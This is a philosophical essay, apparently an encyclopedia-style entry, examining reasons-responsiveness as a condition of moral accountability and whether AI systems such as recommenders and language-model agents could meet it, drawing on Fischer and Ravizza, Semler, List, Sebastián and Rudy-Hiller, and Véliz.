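# Whether AI systems can respond to reasons, and what that would require of a machine

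## What it means to respond to a reason, and why accountability depends on it

Reason-responsiveness (often written "reasons-responsiveness") is the capacity to recognise reasons for and against an action and to act on them. Many philosophers hold that only an agent with this capacity can be accountable, meaning that other people can properly make demands of it, blame it and sanction it for what it did. They developed the idea for human beings, mostly in the debate about free will, where it helps explain why a person acting from a compulsion does not deserve the blame that an ordinary adult would. More recently, some have asked whether a machine could have the capacity. Some see no obstacle in principle. Others think a being must be able to feel, or to bind itself by commitments, before anyone can sensibly hold it to account. Still others look for the capacity in people and machines taken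 together.

A hypothetical video platform trains a recommendation system on records of what users watched, only to predict the probability that a given user will click on a given video. The system ranks the available videos by that probability and shows the top of the list. One user has an eating disorder and clicks on nearly every dieting video, so the system sends her more of them, and her illness gets worse. At a smaller platform, a human editor who picks videos by hand sends the same dieting videos to a subscriber with an eating disorder, and they do the same harm.

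Most people would blame the editor, at least if she knew about the illness or should have known. Blaming the ranking system seems odd, though one might well blame the company that runs it. Both the editor and the system caused the harm, so causation can't explain the difference. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Free Will* gives the example of a branch that falls on a car and breaks its window. The branch is causally but not morally responsible for the damage. The ranking system is much more complicated than a branch, and its output changes when its circumstances change, but it still seems to lack something the editor has. The natural answer, which needs spelling out, is that she could have taken the subscriber's illness as a reason to send something else.

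### Normative and motivating reasons

A normative reason is a consideration that counts for or against an action. The subscriber's illness is a normative reason against sending her dieting videos, whether or not anybody at the platform has noticed it. A motivating reason is the consideration for which an agent acted. The editor's motivating reason for sending the videos might be that they bring in traffic and her bonus depends on traffic. Sometimes the same fact is both kinds of reason. If the editor learns of the illness and switches to gardening videos because of it, the illness counts against sending the dieting videos and also explains why she stopped.

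A person can do what a normative reason supports without acting for that reason. Suppose the platform's licence for the dieting videos runs out and the editor fills the gap with gardening. Her choice now fits the normative reason, but she didn't make it for that reason. We can check this by asking what she would have done had the licence continued. The distinction matters for credit, since nobody would praise her for being considerate, and for prediction, since a lucky match between conduct and reasons gives no ground to expect another next month.

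The same check works on the recommendation system. Say the user goes into hospital and loses interest in dieting. Her predicted clicks fall and the videos stop, which is just what the normative reason recommends. Now say she goes into hospital and keeps clicking from her bed. The predictions stay high and the videos keep coming. She is ill in both versions, and the output follows the clicks. (That verdict holds for a system with clicks as its only target. Whether it extends to every system that lacks a representation of harm is a harder matter.)

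### Fischer and Ravizza's account

Much of the work on the kind of control that accountability requires starts from Fischer and Ravizza's account in *Moral Responsibility for Actions*, a chapter of their 1998 book *Responsibility and Control*. They call it "guidance control", which an agent has over an action if and only if the action comes from the agent's own, moderately reason-responsive mechanism.

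Fischer (2010), in *Precis of My Way*, illustrates guidance control with a car whose steering has a hidden fault. He deliberately turns right, but the car would have gone right even if he had tried to turn left. He guided the car even though he could not have made it go anywhere else. Fischer concludes that responsibility depends on how an action actually came about and does not require that the agent had another option. This makes the account easier to apply to machines in one respect, because a process can have the ingredients of guidance control even if physical law fixes its every step. Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller (2021), in *First-person representations and responsible agency in AI*, adopt a view of this kind partly for that reason. As far as they know, nobody has credited an artificial system with the sort of free will that determinism would rule out.

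Fischer uses "mechanism" to mean little more than the way an action came about, the process that actually produced it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004) shows with an example why he tests the process and not the whole agent. Frank Zappa is playing the banjo. A demon in the form of Jerry Garcia wants him to play and will take control of him at the first sign that he might stop, but Zappa shows no such sign and the demon never acts. If Jimi Hendrix walked in and asked for some guitar instead, Zappa could not oblige, because the demon would step in. So Zappa, as an agent in that situation, is not responsive to reasons. But if the demon were absent and the thinking that led Zappa to play were the same, he would have put the banjo down when Hendrix asked. His actual thinking was therefore responsive, which is why it seems right to say that he played freely.

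Responsiveness itself has two parts. Receptivity is the capacity to recognise reasons, and reactivity is the capacity to act on the reasons one recognises. Both are dispositions, like the fragility of a glass, so observing a single action won't reveal them. One has to ask what would happen in other possible situations in which the same kind of mechanism operates and the agent has *sufficient reason to do otherwise*, that is, reason good enough to justify doing something else. Fischer and Ravizza compare three standards, and they differ in how many of those situations have to come out well:

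- **Strong responsiveness:** in any such situation, the agent recognises the reason, chooses accordingly and does otherwise. (The paper *Reasons-Responsiveness and Moral Responsibility* quotes their wording of this test.)
- **Weak responsiveness:** in at least one such situation, the agent does otherwise for that reason.
- **Moderate responsiveness:** the situations in which the agent recognises the reason form an understandable pattern, some of the reasons recognised are moral ones, and in at least one situation the agent also does otherwise for the reason recognised.

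A supplement to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* gives the example of Matilda, who is waltzing at a dance and enjoying herself immensely. She wouldn't stop for $100, but she needs money and would stop for $1,000. When someone tells her that her mother has had a serious accident and needs help, Matilda says she really ought to go but keeps dancing. She has recognised a sufficient reason to stop and failed to act on it, so she isn't strongly responsive. The same is true of anyone who knowingly does wrong, so a theory that required strong responsiveness would excuse the people blame is meant for. Fischer and Ravizza reject the requirement for this reason.

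Weak responsiveness, by contrast, is too easy to satisfy. Suppose Matilda would stop waltzing for exactly $1,000, but not for $1,001 or any other sum. She counts as weakly responsive because there is one situation in which she would stop, but she doesn't grasp reasons. Moderate responsiveness excludes her but includes the Matilda who would stop for $1,000 or more, and for various other inducements of similar weight, even though she would keep waltzing after the news about her mother. Her "I really ought to" is evidence that she recognises at least one moral reason.

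Strictly, the definition requires a pattern in the reasons the agent recognises, not in what she does. *A Problem for Guidance Control* (Todd and Tognazzini, 2008) gives an example that separates the two. You buy a ticket to the Los Angeles Philharmonic for $50. You would have seen a price of $5 million as a sufficient reason not to buy it, but not a price of $6 million. Unless you have some explanation for this, you don't understand what a price is a reason for, and your recognition of the $5 million price as a reason looks like an accident. The definition that Coates and Swenson quote in *Reasons-responsiveness and degrees of responsibility* (2012) requires the pattern to make sense to a third party who understands the agent's own values and beliefs, but it need not suit everyone's tastes. The pattern also need not be perfect, which allows the troublesome case of an agent who is blind to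 just one kind of reason.

Fischer and Ravizza think a single situation is enough for reactivity because they hold that reactivity is "all of a piece", meaning that a mechanism that can react to any reason to do otherwise can react to all of them. Their thought seems to be that failing to act on a reason one has recognised is ordinary human weakness. If the mechanism has turned recognition into action even once, the capacity is there, and the agent can't plead incapacity on other occasions. A single case isn't enough for recognition, because getting it right is little evidence that someone understands the kind of reason involved. Many critics think that one situation is far too few for reactivity as well, and Fischer has since said that he could give up the "all of a piece" claim if he had to. The agent must also recognise some moral reasons, but the one reason that moves her to do otherwise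 may be entirely selfish.

Coates and Swenson show how little reactivity requires. In their example, Marcia promises to collect a friend from the airport but is depressed and can't get herself off the couch. She knows that the promise is a reason to go, and knows the same about other promises she has broken lately, so her recognition has a pattern. She would also leave the flat if it caught fire, or to claim a million dollars. She therefore counts as responsive to reasons, and so does Thomas, who breaks the same promise because a favourite film is on. Coates and Swenson think that Thomas deserves more blame, because responsiveness comes in degrees and an agent is less responsible the further a situation has to depart from the actual one before the agent reacts. This refinement could matter for machines, since it allows them to be responsive to some degree rather than only fully or not at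 all.

The editor also easily meets the standard for moderate responsiveness. Suppose she read a message from the subscriber's doctor and kept sending dieting videos for the sake of her bonus. Ignoring the doctor doesn't count against her responsiveness, because she would have seen a reason to stop if the subscriber had been fourteen, say, or had begged her to, and she would certainly have stopped if her manager had threatened to fire her.

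The remaining condition, ownership, is that the mechanism must be the agent's own. Fischer and Ravizza added it because someone could implant a perfectly responsive mechanism in a person by hypnosis or brain stimulation. The supplement to *Compatibilism* gives Alfred Mele's case of Beth, whom brainwashers turn overnight, without her knowledge, into a near copy of another woman, Ann. Both women then do the same thing from the same values, but Beth doesn't seem free in the way that Ann is. Fischer and Ravizza attribute the difference to the women's histories. On their account, an agent makes a mechanism its own by taking responsibility for it, which *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)* (Fischer 2006) describes as a gradual process of acquiring certain beliefs through moral education. The agent comes to believe that its choices make a difference in the world and that it is a fair target for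 other people's moral reactions to them. The editor presumably went through something like this as a child. The agent must also acquire these beliefs in an appropriate way, not through deception or brainwashing, although critics reply that a thorough enough manipulator could install the entire process.

### What the agent has to know

Accounts of accountability usually include an epistemic condition as well as a control condition. The epistemic condition concerns what an agent must know, or be able to know, about its action. Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller report general agreement on four things this condition covers.

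1. *The action.* The agent must be aware of what it is doing under a description that makes the action intentional. Someone who knows only that he is contracting his index finger doesn't know, in the relevant sense, that he is pulling a trigger.
2. *Its moral valence*, meaning whether the action is right, wrong or permissible.
3. *Its consequences.* Nobody can foresee all of them, and the usual yardstick is what a reasonable person in the agent's position would have foreseen. A general description will do. The editor need not predict a relapse in March; it is enough if she is aware of a significant risk of harm.
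4. *The alternatives.* For a wrong action, awareness of one permissible alternative is enough. The editor knew about the gardening videos.

The agent doesn't have to be thinking about any of this at the time. Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller favour a dispositional reading, taken from the philosopher Neil Levy, on which the agent must be able to call up the information without special effort and the information must be helping to guide what it does. An absent-minded driver who gets home safely is aware of the traffic lights in this way. Without such a reading, it would be hard to blame people for carelessness, which consists in not thinking about the danger. Responding to a reason doesn't require deliberation either. A person who sees a child drowning and jumps in without a thought has responded to a reason. So a machine's lack of anything like deliberation would do little by itself to show that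 it can't respond to reasons.

Philosophers disagree about whether the epistemic condition is separate from the control condition or part of it. Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller lean towards the second view, because receptivity already includes a capacity to become aware of what matters morally in a situation. On that view, the editor who had no means of finding out about the illness also lacked control over harming the subscriber, so her excuse could be described as either ignorance or lack of control.

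### Attributability, answerability and accountability

"Responsible" has several meanings in moral philosophy, and an agent might be responsible in one sense but not another. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2021), in *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI*, take three of them from the philosopher David Shoemaker. An action is *attributable* to an agent when it expresses the agent's character or attitudes, so that observers can judge the agent by it. An agent is *answerable* for an action when others can properly ask it for the reasons it took to justify the action. An agent is *accountable* when it is a proper target of demands, blame and sanction. Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller don't separate the last two, writing "accountable or answerable" as if they were the same. Fischer presents his conditions as compatible with any plausible specification of responsibility, though in *My Way Replies*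 he suggests that reason-responsiveness gives some help in understanding accountability in particular.

Accountability depends on responsiveness to reasons partly because of fairness, since it seems unreasonable to say that someone deserves punishment for conduct over which she never had any control. It also depends on it because of what blame is about. Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller follow Peter Strawson, for whom resentment and indignation are reactions to an agent's "quality of will", the regard or disregard for others that its conduct reveals. The editor who ignores the doctor's message reveals disregard. If nothing in the ranking process could register the illness as a reason, the steady supply of videos reveals no attitude to the user that anyone could resent. Blame in this sense is also a response to what the agent did, and its purpose is not to improve future behaviour. Engineers who retrain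 the recommendation system after a complaint are therefore fixing it, as they might fix a thermostat, rather than blaming it.

People say they blame machines. Lima and colleagues ran two survey experiments, each with 200 participants, about bail decisions based on real American court data. In one, a human or an AI system advised on the decision, and in the other it made the decision. Participants assigned similar levels of blame, liability and causal responsibility to the AI systems and the humans, and expected both to justify themselves. They gave the humans markedly more of the forward-looking kinds of responsibility, such as having the task or the authority to protect a defendant's rights. The experiments measured what people say when a questionnaire gives them the option of blaming an AI system. Whether the system is a *proper* target of blame is a separate question, which depends on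 whether it meets conditions like the ones above.

### Learned systems

The recommendation system learned its behaviour from training data, and nobody wrote its rules by hand. Engineers start with a mathematical function that contains many adjustable values. They run examples through it, measure how far each output falls from the target, adjust the values to reduce the error, and repeat this many times. The resulting function scores well on the target, but as Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller point out, the programmers do not know which rules it follows to make decisions. So they can't find out whether it is receptive to a particular reason by looking up a line of code. They have to vary its inputs and watch its outputs, or examine its internal workings directly.

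A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece of it. Engineers train the model on a vast body of human writing and then, in most cases, train it further to give answers that people rate well. Many language models write out reasoning before they answer. This chain of thought is also predicted text, and it may or may not match the process that produces the answer. An AI agent is a language model with instructions, memory and tools, such as a search engine or a mailbox, that let it carry out tasks. A platform could give the editor's job to an AI agent, which might open the doctor's message, write a sensible paragraph about eating disorders in its chain of thought, and replace the dieting videos with gardening videos. If the subscriber then asked why her recommendations had changed, the agent would very likely mention her illness.

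## The view that nothing in principle stops a machine from responding to moral reasons

An AI agent that replaces the dieting videos after reading the doctor's message has done what a considerate editor would do. Some philosophers think that such a machine, or at least a better-built successor, could really be responding to the illness as a reason. They claim only that this is possible, and Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller decline to predict whether any actual system will ever qualify. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, argue that current AI systems lack genuine agency but leave room for future machines that are moral agents in a limited way. The failings of a particular chatbot therefore don't refute the view. To refute it, a critic would have to name something that responding to moral reasons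 requires and that no machine could have.

Defenders of the view mostly argue by taking the conditions that philosophers already apply to human beings, working out which capacities those conditions require, and checking whether a machine would have to lack any of them.

### Detecting and representing what matters

Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller take receptivity to be a capacity to detect the morally relevant features of a situation. If someone is drowning, for example, a machine on the bank must be able to detect that she needs help and do something useful, such as pull her out or call someone. They see little difficulty with the response, because existing systems can already do the right sort of thing in at least some situations. Detection looks harder, because cameras and microphones pick up light and sound, and no instrument picks up the fact that someone needs help.

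Their answer is that people have no special sense for it either. We see apples by way of shades and colours, and we notice that a swimmer is in trouble because she is shouting and waving her arms. In general, a system can detect a condition S if it has a distinctive internal state R that correlates with S:

P(S | R) ≠ P(S)

A state R of a system carries information about S if the probability of S given that the system is in R differs from the probability of S alone. Suppose a swimmer has a one in a thousand chance of being in trouble at any given moment, but a two in five chance when the lifeguard robot watching her is in state R. Then R carries information about trouble, even though she is usually safe when the robot is in R. The definition doesn't restrict what R is made of, so a pattern of activity in a trained network could qualify as well as one in a brain.

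Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller acknowledge that correlation isn't enough for representation, which the epistemic condition requires because it requires belief. They understand belief in terms of what it does. To believe that the swimmer is in trouble is, roughly, to be disposed to draw inferences from it, report it sincerely and act on it. The philosopher John Searle held that genuine representation depends on consciousness, which would mean that a machine's states get their meaning only from the people who built it. Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller prefer Nicholas Shea's account, on which an internal state represents something if the system does its job by exploiting a relation between the two. The relation might be a correlation, or a likeness of structure such as a map has to a town. Some stabilising process must also have given the system its job. That process can be natural selection, but it can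 also be learning from feedback, which learned systems go through.

They think three of the four things an agent must be aware of raise no special problem for machines. Trading systems already predict the *consequences* of buying or selling a stock, and compare the *alternatives*, better than any human trader. To represent *moral valence*, a machine needs only a function that takes an action and its circumstances and returns a verdict. The function might return "permissible" for sending dieting videos to a healthy subscriber and "wrong" for sending them to one with an eating disorder. Engineers can build such a function, and the machine can adjust it in response to feedback.

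The step about moral valence receives little argument. Sparks, in *Machines and Moral Judgment*, argues that a machine that applies a moral theory, or predicts what people would call wrong, isn't yet making moral judgements. Someone who takes "right" to mean "maximises utility" has misunderstood the word, because one can always ask whether maximising utility is right. Sparks thinks moral judgement requires "reflective distance", the ability to step back from one's own goals and consider whether it would be good to pursue them, and that an agent trained to maximise a fixed reward lacks it. This requirement makes the task harder, but he sees no reason to think a machine with reflective distance is impossible. Accountability may require less, since many people never question the morality they grew up with and we still blame them when they knowingly violate it.

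### Semler's four capacities

Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, uses a more demanding list of requirements. She imagines computer scientists and philosophers trying to build a robot that is a moral agent, meaning one that can act from moral reasons and be responsible for what it does, but they can't make it conscious. Semler argues that the robot would need four capacities (action, moral concepts, responsiveness to moral reasons and moral understanding) and that it could have all of them without feeling anything.

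*Action* here means intentional action, which on the standard theory is behaviour with the right kind of causal connection to beliefs, desires and intentions. Semler identifies these states by the role they play. For example, Kaitlyn's belief that Switzerland is a country helps lead her to take her passport to Zurich, even if she never consciously thinks about it. A machine could have a state that plays the same role.

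Toddlers can act, but they aren't moral agents because they lack moral concepts. Having a concept roughly means being able to use it accurately and appropriately, which Semler adds may be quite hard. Someone who can think that dogs are cute and cats are scary should also be able to think that cats are cute and dogs are scary. Someone with moral concepts must at least be able to distinguish moral rules, such as keeping promises, from conventions, such as not offering the left hand for a handshake.

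She divides *responsiveness to moral reasons* into three components and illustrates them with a man called Aleks, who can take either of two paths home. The short path is quicker, but he would injure a bystander by taking it, while nobody gets hurt if he takes the long one.

- **Sensitivity to moral features:** Aleks identifies the injury to the bystander as morally relevant.
- **Recognition of those features as reasons:** he counts the injury as a consideration against taking the short path.
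- **Adjustment of action to reasons:** he can change his decision in light of the injury, and would decide differently if the reasons were different.

Sensitivity and recognition need not occur together. A person may know that causing pain is a reason against doing something, but be so bad at reading faces that he fails to notice when someone is in pain. Together the two roughly make up what Fischer and Ravizza call receptivity, and adjustment corresponds to what they call reactivity.

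Semler calls adjustment "regulative control", a term Fischer uses for something else. In *The Value of Moral Responsibility*, Fischer (1999) holds that an agent has regulative control only if it has genuinely accessible alternatives. Zappa lacks it in Fischer's sense, because the demon won't let him stop playing, but he arguably has it in Semler's, because his own thinking was responsive.

The last capacity, *moral understanding*, separates a moral agent from someone who looks up the weight of each consideration in a rulebook and acts accordingly. Semler takes the criteria for it from the philosopher Alison Hills. A person who understands why something is wrong can follow another person's explanation of why, and give one in her own words. She can draw the conclusion from the reasons, give the reasons for the conclusion, and do both in a similar but different case. By this standard, an AI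 agent that understands why it shouldn't send dieting videos to the subscriber with an eating disorder should be able to work out for itself that it shouldn't send betting tips to a recovering gambler, and explain why.

Hills's criteria also help with an objection that Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller consider. The objection is that a machine might label actions as wrong without grasping what makes them wrong, and then its conduct couldn't express any "moral meaning", such as contempt or respect. They reply that philosophers model moral meaning on linguistic meaning, and that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, could already hold an intelligible conversation. That reply seems inadequate, since a machine could talk fluently about respect without grasping what it is. Applying a reason to an unfamiliar case is better evidence of understanding. Semler admits that nothing yet has moral understanding without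 consciousness, so her claim that something could is partly speculative. She thinks her opponents now need to explain what such an agent would be missing.

### Free will

Even someone who grants all this may feel that a machine never really chooses, because it can only do what its program and its inputs make it do. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, takes this worry on directly, and unlike Fischer he insists that a free agent must be able to do otherwise. He defines free will by three conditions:

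1. *Intentional agency.* The system acts in a goal-directed way on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
2. *Alternative possibilities.* It has more than one course of action open to it.
3. *Causal control.* Its beliefs, desires and intentions are what make the difference to what it does.

List proposes that we judge whether a system meets these conditions by asking whether we have good explanatory reasons to view it as meeting them. He adapts this test from Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", the strategy of predicting something's behavior by treating it as an agent with beliefs and desires. Dennett said that anything whose behavior we can predict well enough this way is, by definition, an intentional system. List takes the strategy's success only as evidence of a real capacity, just as the success of explanations that mention gravity is evidence that gravity exists.

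List answers the worry about determinism by distinguishing levels of description. At the lowest level, a computer's exact state may completely fix its next state. A description in terms of beliefs and goals is coarser, so many exact states fit the same description, and some of them may lead to different actions. Given only what the coarser description includes, several actions are possible. One might object that they look possible only because the description leaves things out. List would answer that our best explanations of what agents do, including human agents, are at this coarser level, and that the possibilities relevant to choice are those at the same level.

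Causal control also belongs to the coarser level. When List raises his arm in a committee to vote "yes", his intention to vote "yes" makes the difference. He wouldn't have raised his arm without that intention, and he would still have raised it in slightly different circumstances as long as he had the intention. A complete description of his neurons at that moment is too specific to identify what made the difference.

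A useful test can't admit every device that one *could* describe as choosing. A chess computer evaluates the legal moves and picks the one its objective function rates highest, which sounds like a choice, but one can equally well describe it as following a fixed rule that leads from each position to the next. Because this second description explains its moves without mentioning choices, List says that we shouldn't attribute free will to it, and he says the same about a thermostat. The recommendation system presumably fails the test too, because "it sorts the videos by predicted clicks" explains its output at least as well as "it wants clicks".

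List adds that an AI system could pass his test if its complexity made explanations without agency practically infeasible. Oddly, the system would no longer pass if researchers later learned to explain its workings in simpler terms, even though nothing about it had changed. List can reply that the test only provides evidence of free will, so the researchers would have discovered that the system never had it. That seems right, but it means that people's inability to understand a machine is rather weak evidence of its freedom.

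Free will in this sense is necessary for moral responsibility but not sufficient. List's definition doesn't mention anything moral, and he thinks great apes probably satisfy it. Responsibility also requires moral agency, which includes a capacity for moral cognition that nonhuman animals largely lack. Formosa and colleagues make a similar point with a bear that steals food from campers. The bear acts purposefully and responds to its surroundings, but it doesn't deserve blame. It lacks roughly what Semler's other capacities would supply.

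A critic might also say that a machine's choices really belong to its designers. Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller reply that nobody is the ultimate source of their own character, and that some AI systems have a good deal of leeway because their designers don't fully control what they do. They consider this modest autonomy sufficient. Formosa and colleagues require more autonomy than this, and compare current AI systems to people raised under severe oppression, who can't revise the values others imposed on them. The comparison fits Fischer and Ravizza's ownership condition, which is about how an agent came to have its mechanism, something extra leeway doesn't address. But the obstacle may not be one of principle, because a future machine might be able to examine and revise the values it acquired in training.

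### Whether detection is too cheap

A smoke alarm has an internal state that correlates with fire. When people are asleep upstairs, a fire is morally relevant and a loud noise is an appropriate response. By Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller's definition, the alarm therefore detects something morally relevant and responds appropriately, yet it plainly doesn't respond to moral reasons. If a sophisticated AI system differs from the alarm only in having more and better detectors, it doesn't respond to moral reasons either.

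Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller allow that one could detect a fact without being aware of it as a reason to act, and they don't claim that detection is enough. Semler's doctoral thesis, *On Artificial Moral Agency* (2025), illustrates what is missing with a robot vacuum cleaner that avoids bumping into things, and so avoids bumping into people. It detects people, but not as morally important, because it treats them the same way as table legs. The smoke alarm likewise makes the same noise for burnt toast as for a burning bedroom.

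Recognition also requires that the fact count for or against the options under consideration. The alarm has no options to compare, so it can't treat a fire as a consideration that something else outweighs. Aleks weighs the injury to the bystander against his wish to get home quickly. If he were rushing a dying child to hospital, the risk of bruising someone's arm might not be enough to make him take the long path.

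This still might not be demanding enough. Suppose a route planner scores each path by its speed and deducts a hundred points if it predicts an injury. The injury now counts against the short path, though a large enough saving of time would outweigh it. Semler's thesis suggests that the planner still isn't recognising a moral reason, because one can recognise a reason against an action without recognising the moral one. Her example is a man who refrains from telling a sexist joke only because the women in the room would stop talking to him.

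Semler thinks that all of ChatGPT's reasons were like this when she submitted the thesis in January 2025. She argues that because ChatGPT had learned from human raters' rankings of possible answers, its refusals to produce sexist text tracked people's preferences and not the wrongness of sexism. If the raters had preferred sexist answers, it would have given those.

The point about the raters proves less than it may seem to, because it concerns what the model would have become after different training. We learn about the man's motive by asking what he would do tonight if the women left the room. He might also have told the joke if he had been raised differently, but that doesn't make his actual refusal insincere. Fischer and Ravizza's test keeps the actual mechanism fixed and changes the reasons. Researchers can apply it here by checking whether the model as it now is would write the sexist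 text for an audience that clearly wanted it. That the model learned from rankings doesn't settle the result in advance.

Semler also replies that children, too, learn from praise and scolding, but later become able to reflect critically on moral principles. She doubts that systems trained on patterns and rankings can do the same, but she sees no reason in principle why future AI systems couldn't be moral agents.

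The route planner fails for a simpler reason, which is that its hundred-point deduction applies only to injuries. The planner couldn't explain the deduction or extend it to a path that takes a noisy lorry past a hospice at night. Recognising a moral reason is hard because it draws on moral concepts and some understanding of why the fact matters, and a smoke alarm has neither. But both come in degrees, so it may be impossible to say exactly where recognition begins between the alarm and Aleks.

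### Knowing an action as one's own

The fourth thing an agent must be aware of is its own action, and Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller suspect that this requirement is what really makes people reluctant to hold machines responsible. In an example they borrow from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, someone asks a woman why she is ringing a bell, and she replies that she didn't know she was. Since she didn't know that she was the one ringing it, she didn't ring it intentionally. An agent must represent its action in a first-person way (also called *de se*), as people do when they use the word "I".

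In their main example, set during the pandemic, the authorities distribute a substance that changes the colour of a person's nose if she has COVID-19. Marta believes that infected people should stay at home. She takes the substance and looks in the mirror, but a change in the light hides the new colour, so she sets off for the cinema. She isn't responsible for going out infected because she doesn't know that she is doing so. Then a neighbour shouts, "Marta is going to the cinema with COVID-19." If Marta doesn't realise that the neighbour means her, she now knows that Marta is going out infected and that this is wrong. She still doesn't know that *she* is going out infected, so she still isn't responsible.

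An AI agent could be in the same position. Suppose it reads a complaint that Assistant 12 has been sending dieting videos to a patient. It can represent what Assistant 12 did, the likely consequences and the fact that it was wrong. But unless it represents *itself* as Assistant 12, it has no more reason to change its own behaviour than any other reader of the complaint. Having a name wasn't enough for Marta, and according to Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller it wouldn't be enough for the agent either, because first-person awareness isn't a matter of having a name, tag or variable that belongs only to oneself.

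They support this with an argument about two robots, adapted from David Lewis. C3PO and R2D2 are in the same place, where C3PO is calling out what happens and R2D2 is beeping. Each knows every fact about the place that could be written in a book. Information normally works by ruling out possibilities. If you learn that there is a sofa in the left corner, you can rule out every situation in which there is a chair there instead. The robots have ruled out every situation except the actual one, and both know that C3PO is talking and R2D2 is beeping, but neither can work out from this which robot it is. More facts about the place won't help, because there are no other situations left to rule out. "I am C3PO" would instead tell the robot where *it* is within the actual situation.

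A person with the robots' knowledge would know who she was, because she would also have conscious experience. Some philosophers therefore explain first-person representation by consciousness. Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller object that this explains something mysterious by something even more mysterious. In his own work, Sebastián explains first-person representation by self-maintenance instead. Living things act to preserve the conditions they need to go on existing, and on his account the most basic first-person representations are those that play a certain role in this activity. He and Rudy-Hiller see no reason in principle why a machine couldn't maintain itself, but they leave the question open. They conclude that whether a machine could be responsible depends on the correct theory of first-person representation, which nobody has established yet.

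A more radical reply is that first-person representation is nothing special. Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller mention that Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, and separately Ofra Magidor, have argued for this view. If they are right, the last apparent barrier disappears, and the common intuition that machines can't be responsible is unjustified. Semler cites Cappelen and Dever for the related claim that an agent can act without any first-person states.

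The human editor shows why someone might find this plausible. Suppose she knows that subscriber 4071 is ill, but doesn't realise that subscriber 4071 is the woman whose list she is editing. She won't change the list, because she hasn't connected two ways of picking out the same person. We wouldn't conclude from this that knowledge about subscribers requires a special kind of representation. Perhaps Marta has likewise failed to connect "Marta" and "I". A defender of first-person representation will answer that the editor can use her knowledge only when she connects it to the list that *she* is editing, and that this connection requires a first-person representation.

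A machine might not need that thought while it is acting. If a representation of what is happening feeds directly into the controls, the machine can stop sending the videos without first working out whose controls they are. Recognising last week's videos as its own work would be harder, since the record of them might look just like a record of another agent's work.

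## The view that only a being that can feel can act for moral reasons

Semler's imagined robot can act, use moral concepts, and respond to and understand moral reasons, but it feels nothing. Some philosophers think no such robot is possible, because a being without pleasures or pains of its own can at best behave *as if* it were responding to moral reasons. If they are right, better detectors and better reasoning alone will never make a machine accountable.

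### Moral zombies

Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, defends this view with a thought experiment. A philosophical zombie is an exact physical copy of a human being that behaves just as a human would but has no experiences. Philosophers invented it to argue that consciousness is not purely physical. Véliz's moral zombie gives to charity and betrays its friends as people do, but it never feels empathy or guilt. It can do good and harm, as a hurricane can, but she argues that we can't coherently think of it as a moral agent.

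Algorithms, in her view, are partial versions of moral zombies. They already do some things that people do, such as selecting job candidates, and she takes it that they do them without sentience, the capacity to feel pleasure and pain. Her argument comes to this:

1. To act for a moral reason, an agent must understand the moral significance of what it does, which includes understanding what it is to inflict pain.
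2. Nobody can understand what it is to inflict pain without some experience of pain.
3. To act for a moral reason, an agent must also value something, because a reason is a consideration that matters to the agent.
4. A being that can't feel can't value anything.
5. Algorithms and moral zombies can't feel.

It follows that neither can act for moral reasons or be accountable. The premises about understanding (1 and 2) and those about valuing (3 and 4) form separate arguments for this conclusion, so a critic has to refute both.

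Véliz thinks premise 2 requires only a rough knowledge of what pleasure and pain are like. Someone who has never given birth, for example, can sympathise with a woman in labour. When we consider doing something that would injure a person, we imagine the result and may flinch, which helps to hold us back. On premise 4, she thinks the "values" of an unfeeling machine could only be items on a list, perhaps each with a numerical weight. She follows David Hume, who held that beliefs alone never move anyone to act morally and that some sentiment is also needed.

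Véliz's example is a robot that sees someone struggling with heavy shopping and offers to carry it. She says that a kind passer-by would see the struggle as a reason to help, whereas for the robot it is an instruction. The robot has no desire to relieve the person's arms and does not know what aching arms feel like.

The word "instruction" fits a system whose programmer wrote a rule about heavy bags. It fits a learned system less well, since nobody wrote the rule. But Véliz could drop the word and still distinguish a fact that triggers a helpful response from a fact that matters to the helper.

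### Persuading an algorithm

Véliz also claims that we can programme an algorithm but cannot *persuade* it by giving it good reasons. One of her examples is software that finds customers for expensive, low-quality American colleges by looking for people in poor areas who have clicked on adverts for payday loans. Nobody could argue this software out of targeting vulnerable people, because it cannot process arguments. The same is true of the system that recommends dieting videos.

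She published this in April 2021, before conversational language models came into wide use. If you tell such a model that its joke for a colleague's leaving card will remind him of his divorce, it will usually write a different one without being reprogrammed. Her claim is therefore out of date as an account of what can change a machine's behaviour.

She makes a related claim that has lasted better, which is that algorithms can't evaluate the objective they were built for and change course accordingly. A language model can certainly criticise an objective, and may refuse a task because of it. But an ordinary conversation doesn't alter the values that training gave the model, so whatever it concedes will usually have no effect on its next conversation with someone else. (Few people change their deepest motives after one argument either.)

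Véliz's main argument is unaffected, because it never assumed that arguments can't change what a machine does. A moral zombie behaves like a person, so one could talk it into or out of doing things. Véliz imagines someone asking a zombie to stop stepping on her foot because it hurts. The zombie steps off, but Véliz doubts that it is responding to the reason it was given, since it has never felt pain.

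The zombie would pass Fischer and Ravizza's test for moderate responsiveness as easily as its human copy. It would step off the foot for all the usual reasons, in an understandable pattern, and would stay where it was if the foot were made of plaster. So Véliz must hold that no pattern of responses, however rich, is enough for receptivity to moral reasons. Neither the failures of older systems nor better behaviour from language models is therefore evidence for or against her view.

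### Moral judgement and the problem of codes

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser reached a similar conclusion in 2015 while writing about autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without direct human control. They offered two objections meant to hold however much the engineering improves. The Philosophical Disquisitions blog post *Should we stop killer robots?* (2015) summarises the core of the first objection in this argument. A machine can exercise moral judgement only if moral judgement is *codifiable*, meaning reducible to an exhaustive list of principles. Moral judgement isn't codifiable, so no machine can exercise it.

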